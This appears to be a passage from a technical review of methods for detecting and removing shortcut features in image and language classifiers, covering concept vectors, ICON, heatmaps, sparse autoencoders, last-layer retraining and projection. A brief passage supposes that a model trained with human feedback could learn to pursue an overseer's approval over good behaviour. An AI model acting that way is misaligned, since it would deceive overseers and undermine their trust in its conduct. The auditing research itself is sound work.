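Experimenters can plant a shortcut by, for example, pasting a hospital tag onto the X-rays of one class and training a network on the altered images. They then check whether an inspection method detects the tag. They can also apply the method to a network trained on the unaltered images, where detecting the tag would be a false positive.

A network may not come to rely on a cue just because someone planted it, so the experimenters must check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, add the cue to images that the network has not assigned to class j, the class that the cue accompanied in training. They then compute

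spurious score = share of those images that the network now assigns to class j

A network counted as reliant on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every cue tested.

Planted shortcuts can test an inspection method on two tasks: checking whether a network relies on a cue the auditor already suspects, and finding cues the auditor doesn't suspect. Methods that do well at the first can be useless for the second. Researchers also use planted shortcuts to compare methods for removing shortcuts, and they similarly plant objectives in language models to test audits.

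### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method that became standard for testing a named concept. The auditor collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v. For some concepts in the study, about 30 pictures were enough.

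So far this is an ordinary linear probe, which can only show that the layer encodes stripes. To measure reliance, the method computes how fast the score for a class changes as the activations move along v:

S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations for picture x, and h_k is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for class k. The TCAV score (short for "testing with concept activation vectors") is

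TCAV = (pictures of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all pictures of class k)

A score near 1 for stripes and zebras means a small step towards "striped" would raise the network's zebra output for nearly every zebra picture. Any random set of pictures also produces a vector, so the researchers repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

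The two-number network from the first section, with output 0.2s + 1.0t, shows how the TCAV score can mislead. For every picture, the derivative is 0.2 along the shape axis and 1.0 along the texture axis. Both are positive, so both concepts have a score of 1, although the network relies five times as much on texture. Kim and colleagues mention that the score could use the size of the derivative as well as its sign.

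A tilted vector causes a worse error. Suppose the weight on shape is zero, and most of the auditor's examples of a cat's outline also have cat fur. The classifier might then learn the vector (0.8, 0.6), which points partly along texture. The derivative is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6, so shape again scores 1, even though the network ignores it.

A concept vector can point partly in the wrong direction even when the examples are well chosen. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, point out that a classifier is trained to find the weights that best separate two sets of examples, and activations unrelated to the concept can help separate them. Suppose one unit's activation is the concept's signal plus noise, and a second unit's is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the classifier gives them equal and opposite weights,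 even though adding the concept to a picture changes only the first unit.

Pahde and colleagues replace the classifier's weights with a vector based on covariance:

v = cov(a, c) / var(c)

where a is the list of activations and c is 1 for pictures with the concept and 0 for the rest. With such yes-or-no labels, v is simply the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In the example, it gives the second unit a weight of zero.

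To compare the two vectors, the researchers added a timestamp to 1 percent of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs and brightened 20 percent of one class of hand X-rays. They also used computer-generated birds whose parts they could swap. They knew the concept's true direction because they could produce any image with and without the concept. The covariance-based vector was closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, on all three sets of images. The classifier's weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. High probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the probe's direction is the right one for measuring or removing a concept.

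The difference between two averages also has a weakness, because it includes any other difference between the two groups of pictures. If every timestamp is on a picture of a melanoma, and most of the other pictures show harmless moles, the vector for "timestamp" points partly towards melanoma.

### Reliance and correlation in the audit data

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trace such errors to examining one concept at a time. If a network that reads brain scans relies on sex, and income correlates with sex among the people in the audit, a probe can predict income from the activations. An auditor who looks only at income will then suspect the wrong concept. Any concept that correlates with the diagnosis raises the same problem, because a probe's accuracy reflects both what the network has learned and the correlations in the audit data.

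Their method, ICON, divides a layer's variance jointly among all the candidate concepts and the outcome that the network was trained to predict. Let H be the table of activations, with one row per image, and C the table of concepts and outcome for the same images, with every column standardised.

The first step finds a weighted sum of activations and a weighted sum of concepts that vary together as much as possible:

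maximise cov(Hu, Cw), with ‖u‖ = ‖w‖ = 1

Statisticians call this partial least squares. ICON subtracts what each pair of sums accounts for and looks for another pair in the remainder. It stops when a new pair would explain less than 1 percent of the total squared covariance between the two tables.

The second step shares out the credit. For each pair, ICON predicts the activation sum Hu from the concepts, adding them one at a time in order of their weight in w. A concept receives credit only for variance that the concepts before it have not explained. Over all pairs i, the importance of concept k in the layer is

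importance of k = Σ_i ‖γ_i‖² × ΔSS_ik / Var(H)

where ΔSS_ik is the extra variance that concept k explains in activation sum i, and ‖γ_i‖² converts this into variance of the whole layer. The importances and the unexplained share add up to 1 in every layer, so the auditor can follow a concept from the early layers to the output.

Suppose, as an invented example, that sex alone explains 50 percent of the variance in an activation sum, income alone explains 15 percent, and the two together explain 51 percent. If sex has the larger weight, the rule assigns 50 percent to sex and the remaining 1 percent to income. This split is a convention, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot show which of two correlated variables their shared variance belongs to. They chose a rule that favours the stronger variable because it reduces false alarms.

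The researchers tested ICON on small artificial images built from 16 visual attributes. Of 100 candidate concepts, only 15 influenced the images. Another 60 correlated with one of those 15 but had no influence themselves, so their true importance was zero. The researchers found the true importance of the others by varying each concept and measuring how much of a layer's variance it caused. They trained 90 networks and compared ICON with seven other methods, giving every method 500 images and 30 of the concepts. The error ranges from 0 for a perfect answer to 1 for a completely wrong one.

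| Layer | ICON's error | Lowest error among the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

An error of 0.34 means that ICON still assigned about a third of the importance to the wrong variables. Its main advantage was in rejecting concepts that were only correlated with a real one. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe gave these concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance ICON gave them grew by a factor of at most 1.2. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to probes and concept vectors, whose scores were never meant as shares of variance.

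The second test used 24,536 photographs of skin lesions. The researchers made versions of the dataset in which 0 to 90 percent of the melanoma photographs contained an inserted image of a microscope lens, and trained a network on each version. The lens accounted for up to 7 points of a network's accuracy. The share of total importance that ICON assigned to the lens at the output, among all the supplied variables, rose from about 0 to 43 percent. In a network trained without the lens, ICON found it in the early layers but not the later ones. The early detection was expected because the lens was visible in the audit pictures.

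They then audited that clean network with sets of pictures in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma, up to 0.94. The linear probe assigned the lens up to 12 percent of the importance in the last two layers, although no lens appeared in the network's training pictures. ICON assigned it less than 1 percent in all nine audit sets. The researchers also added a timestamp that was absent from every network's training pictures and correlated it with the lens. ICON's figure for the timestamp was also below 1 percent, while the covariance-based concept vector assigned it about 9 percent and the original concept vector between 0.5 and 11 percent.

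This is strong evidence that a probe can falsely indicate that a network learned a shortcut that exists only in the audit data. It is less clear how often ICON would miss a real shortcut, because Rane and colleagues measured its response to real shortcuts on an audit set where the lens and melanoma had a correlation of only 0.30. If a shortcut and the label almost always occur together, a rule that assigns their shared variance to the stronger variable may assign the label variance that is due to the shortcut. An auditor would do better to include pictures in which only one of the two is present.

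ICON's scores in the hidden layers also measure what the network encodes, not what it relies on. In the artificial images, concepts that were visible but irrelevant to the answer accounted for 72 to 84 percent of the true importance in the third-to-last layer, but 1 to 2 percent at the output. The researchers therefore recommend following a concept through the layers and confirming any suspicion with a separate test.

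They did this for two networks trained on brain scans. One distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. ICON attributed that network's output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained it on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53 percent, so most of its advantage over guessing had come from sex.

The other network estimated age. ICON attributed 77 percent of the output's variance to age, whereas a probe also ranked employment status and sex highly. A statistical test checked whether the estimates still depended on a concept after accounting for age and the other leading candidates. It found small dependences on the three concepts ICON ranked highest after age, but none on the concepts only the probe ranked highly.

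ICON users must list the concepts and label them in every audit picture, so the method can test named shortcuts but cannot find unnamed ones. It also assumes that the layer encodes concepts linearly. The unexplained share therefore includes anything the layer encodes nonlinearly as well as any concepts missing from the list, so it can be only an ambiguous warning that the list is incomplete. In the skin-lesion networks, this share was about 80 percent or more in every hidden layer, with or without the planted lens. At the output, it was 55 percent for the clean network and 42 percent for one that relied on the lens, so a large unexplained share did not identify the network with the shortcut.

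### Shortcuts that the auditor does not suspect

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations can alert someone to a shortcut they have not been told to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as the cue. They examined four kinds of heatmap, as well as TCAV and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction.

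The table compares each heatmap for a tagged picture with an ideal map that marks only the tag. It uses a measure of visual similarity on which two unrelated pictures score close to 0 and identical ones score 1.

| Heatmap method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
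| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but also when the network did not, and for the dogs the two cases hardly differed. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. The heatmaps did even worse with the blurred background, which none of them reliably revealed.

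To imitate an auditor who does not know about the tag, the researchers compared the two networks' heatmaps on pictures without it. They conclude that the heatmaps give no warning. The heatmaps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. But separately trained networks may produce different heatmaps anyway, and an auditor normally has no clean copy of the network to compare with. Failure was also to be expected because a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture.

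This makes the test hard. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the aeroplane padding, which they had not suspected, by grouping heatmaps for whole categories of pictures that contained it. An auditor with access to the training images could find a common tag the same way, and the experiment with untagged pictures does not rule this out.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers named them, but had trouble with the blur even then. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores for the normal network and the shortcut network were statistically indistinguishable. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, unlike the concept vectors in the skin-lesion test. The audit data may explain the difference, since Rane and colleagues deliberately made the artefact coincide with the diagnosis. Ranking the training images helped only if the auditor started from a picture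 that contained the cue.

In the final experiment, 200 people saw predictions from a dog classifier, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using it. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The table gives the median rating for the network with the shortcut.

| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
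| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who saw TCAV scores and knew what to look for tended to reject the network. The other explanations moved the median rating to 3, the middle of the scale, which suggests that people had some doubt but did not detect the shortcut. Influential training images also produced a median of 3 for a normal network, so they lowered confidence in both good and bad networks.

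*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown shortcuts. It proposes scoring all kinds of explanation on a common scale by comparing explanations from networks with and without a shortcut. This comparison can show that an explanation contains information about the shortcut. The experiment with 200 people more directly addresses whether a person with a single network would notice that information.

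### Why simple features stand out

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular feature often looks for the largest patterns in the activations, by plotting them or by training a sparse autoencoder. The largest patterns are not necessarily the important ones. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to output several features separately, so that each was equally necessary to the task.

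In the basic experiment, the input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one digit. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new inputs. For each feature the researchers then measured

R² = 1 − (variance left after predicting the activations from the feature) / (total variance)

In the layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance than the hard one. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

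Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in different ways, using intermediate results that account for some of the variance but don't match the feature. When the researchers counted every pattern of the four relevant digits and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up, gives the same two causes and cites similar findings in larger models trained on more natural data.

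Rare features also accounted for less variance than common ones, even when the network predicted both without error. The pattern has exceptions. In pictures of single objects, convolutional networks without skip connections (links that carry activations past some layers) represented colour most strongly, while ResNets, which have them, represented shape most strongly, even though shape was the slowest feature to learn. With three objects in each picture and simpler labels, ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape.

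Lampinen and colleagues checked that both features in the basic experiment affected the output. Adding or subtracting the average difference in activations between inputs with and without a feature changed the network's answers for that feature and left the other alone. The hard feature needed a smaller change because it accounted for less of the variance. But when they kept only the two largest components of the activations, the network's answers were still perfect for the easy feature and at chance for the hard one. Someone who plotted those two components would have concluded that the network computed only the easy feature.

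Because of this bias, an auditor should find a shortcut more easily than the intended concept if the shortcut is simpler, but the network will seem to rely on it more than it does. A complicated or rare shortcut may hardly show at all. ICON has the same limitation because its scores are shares of variance. In a hidden layer, it would presumably give a low score to a hard feature even if the network relied on it as much as on an easy one.

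### Are the features in a sparse autoencoder real?

Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for finding features that nobody has named. They are trained to reconstruct activations with as little squared error as possible. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this favours features with high variance, so an autoencoder may miss others that matter to the network. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test how far an auditor can trust the resulting set of features.

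Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on planted features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial activations of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. Each autoencoder had the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones.

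When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them and the other three autoencoders recovered almost none. TopK allows a fixed number of active features for each input, and the researchers suggest that this strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. The choice of autoencoder can therefore determine whether an auditor can find a feature at all, and good reconstruction does not show which autoencoder is the right one. A shortcut that affects one picture in a thousand is the kind of feature that would be missing from the recovered set.

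Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normally trained autoencoders with ones whose training they restricted. In one version, the feature directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In another, the encoder's weights, which determine when each feature is active, were random and fixed. A milder version let each direction change, but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

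The handicapped versions scored close to the regular ones on the usual tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could describe the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding single features that match a chosen concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts by changing features.

These results depend heavily on the mild version, which is only partly random. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction. With fully fixed directions or encoders, the editing score fell to about 0.6, and the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to about 0.6. However, single features still matched concepts almost as well. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by chance. An auditor who searches a dictionary for a suspected shortcut is therefore likely to find a plausible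 match whether or not the network relies on that shortcut.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, borrows a statistical method for limiting such chance matches. It gives every feature an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label. A classifier then predicts the label from the features and knockoffs together. The statistic for feature j is

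W_j = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its knockoff|

A feature without any real link to the label should lose to its knockoff as often as it wins. The number of features that lose by a given margin therefore estimates how many win by that margin through luck. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below q, the method chooses the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of features with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

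Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features in one layer of a small language model, using film reviews labelled positive or negative. With q at 10 percent, 129 features passed, of which about 13 could be false. The paper describes the other 75 percent as noise or spurious correlation, but some of them may be real, because the method limits false discoveries and does not measure how many real features it misses. Its guarantee also assumes that the features roughly follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful for activations that are often zero.

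A more basic problem is that the test can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended concept. The test measures whether a feature predicts the label in the data, and a shortcut feature does so by definition. The method can keep an auditor from chasing coincidences among thousands of features, but it doesn't show whether the language model relies on a feature, because the calculation doesn't use the model's output.

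A feature is also of little use for monitoring if it vanishes when someone rephrases the input. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. They trained TopK autoencoders on the language model GPT-2, varying the dictionary size and the number of features that could be active at once. Raising that number from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered the rate at which rare features stayed active from 64.5 to 49.7 percent. Dictionary size made little difference, and common features stayed much more stable.

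The cause is TopK's cutoff, which keeps only the highest-ranked features. Rare features often rank just above it, so a slight change in the activations can push them out. Among active features nearest the cutoff, 94 percent disappeared in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6 percent of those furthest from it. Adding a training objective that keeps features ranked above their closest competitors raised the survival rate of rare features by 8.8 percentage points, with little effect on reconstruction.

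Huang and colleagues note that some rare features respond to particular words, and these should disappear when the wording changes. A feature that follows a stock phrase instead of its meaning may be exactly the kind of shortcut an auditor is looking for. Low stability under paraphrase can therefore indicate either an unreliable dictionary or a real surface cue. To tell which, the auditor needs to change the phrase in the input and see whether the model's answer changes.

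## Removing a shortcut by editing the representation

Deleting a feature from a network's activations gives stronger evidence that the network relies on it than reading it out with a probe does. Suppose a bird classifier mistakes ducks on land for land birds, and a researcher predicts that it will stop once information about the background is deleted from its activations. If it does stop, the network relied on the background. The same edit may also repair the network, and most of the evidence comes from researchers who were trying to make such repairs.

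As with any ablation, the edit may also damage other information, or a backup feature may take over. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports the backup problem in networks that told cats from dogs. The training pictures contained eight planted shortcuts, including a colour tint and a border, which usually agreed with the label. Alavi randomised one shortcut at a time in the pictures and counted how many answers changed. In three of five runs, this test detected none of the shortcuts, because the other seven were enough to keep the answers the same. Measuring the change in the network's score instead revealed all eight.

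The depth of the edit matters too. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, make a copy of an image without some cue, such as its background, and run both versions through the network. At one layer, they replace the activations at the cue's original location with those from the copy. They then compute

W = (z − z_edited) / (z − z_removed)

where z is the original image's score for the predicted class, z_removed is the copy's score, and z_edited is the score after the replacement. If the score is 8 with the cue and 3 without it, an edit that lowers it to 4 gives W = 0.8, and one that lowers it only to 7.5 gives W = 0.1.

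Wang and Lu find that W stays high at first and drops sharply in later layers, after the cue's influence has spread to other parts of the image. A late edit in one place may therefore change nothing even though the network relied on the cue. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because if a vision transformer takes its label from the classification token, replacing the representations of image patches after the last layer cannot affect the answer.

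### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, leave the features alone and change only how much each one counts:

1. Train a network in the usual way on all the data.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns features into scores, and freeze the rest.
3. Collect a small set of examples in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common.
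4. Train a new last layer on the frozen features of these examples, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero.

The new layer is in effect a linear probe for the label that replaces the old output layer. If it works, the frozen layers must already have encoded the intended feature.

The main test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95 percent of the 4,795 training pictures, and only 56 pictures show the rarest combination of bird and background. The table gives accuracy in percent on this and three other tasks. "Worst group" is the combination of label and shortcut on which the network is least accurate. The average weights each combination by how common it is in training.

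| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Whether two sentences agree | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comment or not | Mentions of groups, such as a religion | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

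Average accuracy fell by four or five points on three of the four tasks, which is expected when a network stops using a cue that is usually right.

The bird classifiers had learned to recognise birds nearly as well as a network trained only on grey backgrounds, even though they often followed the background when it was there. With standard training, worst-group accuracy was 73.8 percent on pictures with backgrounds and 93.7 percent when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. When every training picture had a matching background, the figures were 38.4 and 94.0 percent. The network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5 percent.

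These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so some of the features may have come from that training. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on two-part pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten digit as the shortcut. When the digit matched the label 95 or 99 percent of the time, a linear readout could classify the other half of the picture almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit always matched the label, the readout still worked if the other half was a second digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck.

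Alavi found a clearer failure in networks trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four planted shortcuts. Before any correction, accuracy was 99.2 percent on ordinary test pictures and zero on the worst group. Retraining the whole network on pictures with randomised shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9 percent, but retraining only the last layer on such pictures raised it to just 19.0. Retraining the last layer on balanced data, as Kirichenko and colleagues do, gave 43.6 percent, which is worse than guessing. Alavi concludes that the network had never represented the animals. On a bird task with an ImageNet-trained network, by contrast, retraining the last layer gave 95.7 percent and retraining everything gave 98.2.

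Last-layer retraining also shows how much of the preference for texture comes from the output weights. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only those weights on Stylized-ImageNet, shape bias rose from 21.4 to 34.0 percent, compared with 81.4 percent when the whole network is trained on the same images. The output weights therefore account for about a fifth of the difference, and the rest depends on the features the earlier layers compute.

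### Projecting out a direction

Projection applies the ablation formula from the first section. For activations a and a shortcut direction v of length 1, it gives

a′ = a − (v·a)v

In the two-number network, where the score is 0.2 × shape + 1.0 × texture, a cat with an elephant's skin has activations (1, −1). Removing the texture direction, v = (0, 1), leaves (1, 0) and changes the answer from "elephant" to "cat".

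Suppose the estimated direction is slightly wrong and points partly along shape, with v = (0.6, 0.8). For the same picture, v·a = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so a′ = (1.12, −0.84).

| Picture | Direction removed | Activations afterwards | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with elephant skin | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | +0.20 | cat |
| Cat with elephant skin | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.12, −0.84) | −0.62 | elephant |
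| Ordinary cat | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | +0.20 | cat |
| Ordinary cat | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.16, −0.12) | −0.09 | elephant |

Editing with the tilted vector doesn't correct the network's classification of the conflict picture, and it makes the network misclassify an ordinary cat. A researcher who saw accuracy fall might attribute the whole drop to the removal of texture, although the edit also removed most of the shape information from the ordinary cat's representation.

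Delzer and Bender describe a version of projection, called P-ClArC, with two safeguards. Its direction is a concept activation vector computed from pictures of a single class, so that differences between the classes do not leak into it. It also sets the shortcut to a typical value instead of zero:

a′ = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

Here z is the average activation vector of pictures without the shortcut, and the projection should leave the activations of such pictures almost unchanged. The method still assumes that the directions for the shortcut and the intended feature are nearly at right angles. It also applies the same projection to every class, even though a colour may be a shortcut for one class and a legitimate cue for another.

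Developers often retrain the layers after the projection to adapt them to its output. The layers before it must stay frozen, or training may move the shortcut to a new direction that the projection misses. Concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, also blocks unwanted directions during training.

### Switching off sparse features

Last-layer retraining needs examples in which the shortcut and the label disagree, and projection needs someone to have named the shortcut. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, wanted a method that needs neither. They used Pythia-70M, a small language model, to build a classifier that told professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. The procedure had five steps:

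1. Train sparse autoencoders on several parts of each layer.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's error would change if each feature were zero. The estimate multiplies the change in the feature by the slope of the error, summed over ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. This identified 67 influential features.
3. Have a person inspect the texts that activate each feature most, and the words whose probability changes most without it. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women.
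4. Set those 55 features to zero.
5. Optionally, train the edited classifier further on the same biographies.

The table shows results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column gives the percentage of answers that match the person's gender, which would be about 50 if gender played no part.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
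| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then trained further | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 single neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The researchers judged what each feature did before removing it, and the classifier's answers then changed as expected. This is good evidence that the classifier relied on gender through those features. Further training did not bring the shortcut back, even though gender still predicted every label. Removing sparse features also worked much better than removing single neurons, even though the researchers had used balanced, labelled data to choose the neurons.

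The claim that the method works when researchers don't know the shortcut in advance is harder to assess. The researchers had built the gender correlation into the data, so they knew what to look for when they judged the features. The autoencoders also left 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and the researchers could not have inspected or removed a shortcut encoded in that part.

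Marks and colleagues chose this extreme case partly because they were concerned that, in training with human feedback, an overseer's approval and good behaviour may predict the reward equally well. Step 3 would then be much harder, because recognising that a feature concerns gender is easier than telling whether it concerns approval or good behaviour.

### Five methods with little data

Waterbirds provides hundreds of exceptions to its shortcut, but a hospital may have only a few. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods under those conditions:

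- **Last-layer retraining**, on a small balanced set.
- **Group DRO**, which continues training every layer and gives more weight to the combinations of label and shortcut with the highest error.
- **Projection**, in the P-ClArC version.
- **A sensitivity penalty** (RR-ClArC), which adds (∇score · v)² to the training error, so that the score stops changing along the shortcut's direction.
- **Counterfactual distillation** (CFKD), in which an image generator alters each picture until the network's answer changes. A teacher then judges whether the correct label has really changed. If it hasn't, the altered picture joins the training set with its original label.

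The researchers trained small convolutional networks from scratch on five kinds of image. For four of these, they made two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label 98 percent of the time in both classes, leaving eight exceptions per class for training and two for validation. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut correlated with the label in only one class. The fifth kind consisted of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which a follicle's size naturally correlated with its stage of growth.

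The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four combinations of label and shortcut. Here every method except counterfactual distillation had the true shortcut labels.

| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | Projection | Penalty | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square's brightness / background, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
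| Same, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smile / watermark, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Same, asymmetric | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond hair / gender, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Same, asymmetric | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Tumour / hospital's colour cast, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
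| Same, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicle stage / size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Counterfactual distillation came first in six of the nine cases, but its teacher gave it a large advantage. The teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, and it supplied information that the other methods lacked. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage except on the follicles, because its balanced set consisted of 32 pictures from the original training data. The networks already classified nearly all of these correctly, which left little error to learn from. On the follicles it had 93 pictures per combination and came second.

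Delzer and Bender then repeated the tests without the true shortcut labels, using clusters of similar heatmaps to identify which pictures contained the shortcut. They got usable labels in only five of the nine cases. Automatic clustering rarely worked, so they mostly outlined the clusters by hand. In the smile task, only 20 percent of the pictures in one of the rare groups had the right label. Some clusters formed around other cues, such as a black bar across a few tissue images, all of which happened to be in one class. These cues may have been real, unplanned shortcuts.

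Most results got worse with the clustered labels, but some improved. On the follicles, the sensitivity penalty's score fell from 79.8 to 68.8 percent, below that of the uncorrected network. Its score rose from 79.6 to 86.8 percent on the symmetric squares, where the clustered labels were nearly identical to the true ones.

Delzer and Bender attribute such swings mainly to how they had to choose between models. Projection and the penalty have many settings, including which layer to edit and how to estimate v, and the researchers picked whichever setting did best on the validation images. With only two images in a rare combination, a single image changes that combination's accuracy by 50 points and the overall average by 12.5. In the symmetric version, a model that guessed on the four rare images would get them all right one time in sixteen, so a long search will probably find some models that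 do so by chance.

For asymmetric blond hair, projecting at layer 1 did best in validation, but layer 6 did best on the test images. On the follicles, projection reached 76.6 percent using a classifier's weights, the vector that did best in validation, but would have reached 81.1 percent with a covariance-based vector. Group DRO, which had only one setting to tune, gave steadier results. An auditor who deletes a direction and sees no improvement can't conclude that the network didn't use the shortcut, because they may have chosen the wrong layer or vector.

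### Several shortcuts at once

Delzer and Bender corrected one shortcut at a time, but real photographs often contain several. To study this case, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built a set of pictures called UrbanCars in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each picture shows a city car or a country car, with a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car 95 percent of the time, independently, so both match in 90.25 percent of the pictures and neither does in 0.25 percent. The researchers measured how far accuracy falls when only the background is mismatched, when only the object is, and when both are.

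They report that many correction methods reduce reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on the other. Alavi later saw this pattern with Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to examples a first network got wrong. The method removed the loss of accuracy from unusual backgrounds but increased the loss from unusual objects to 16.4 points.

Li and colleagues also discovered a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every validation picture lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, and the average loss across the models they tested was 10.7 points. Reducing the use of texture increased reliance on this watermark by only one of two measures. For a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the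 standard network, but lowered overall accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7.

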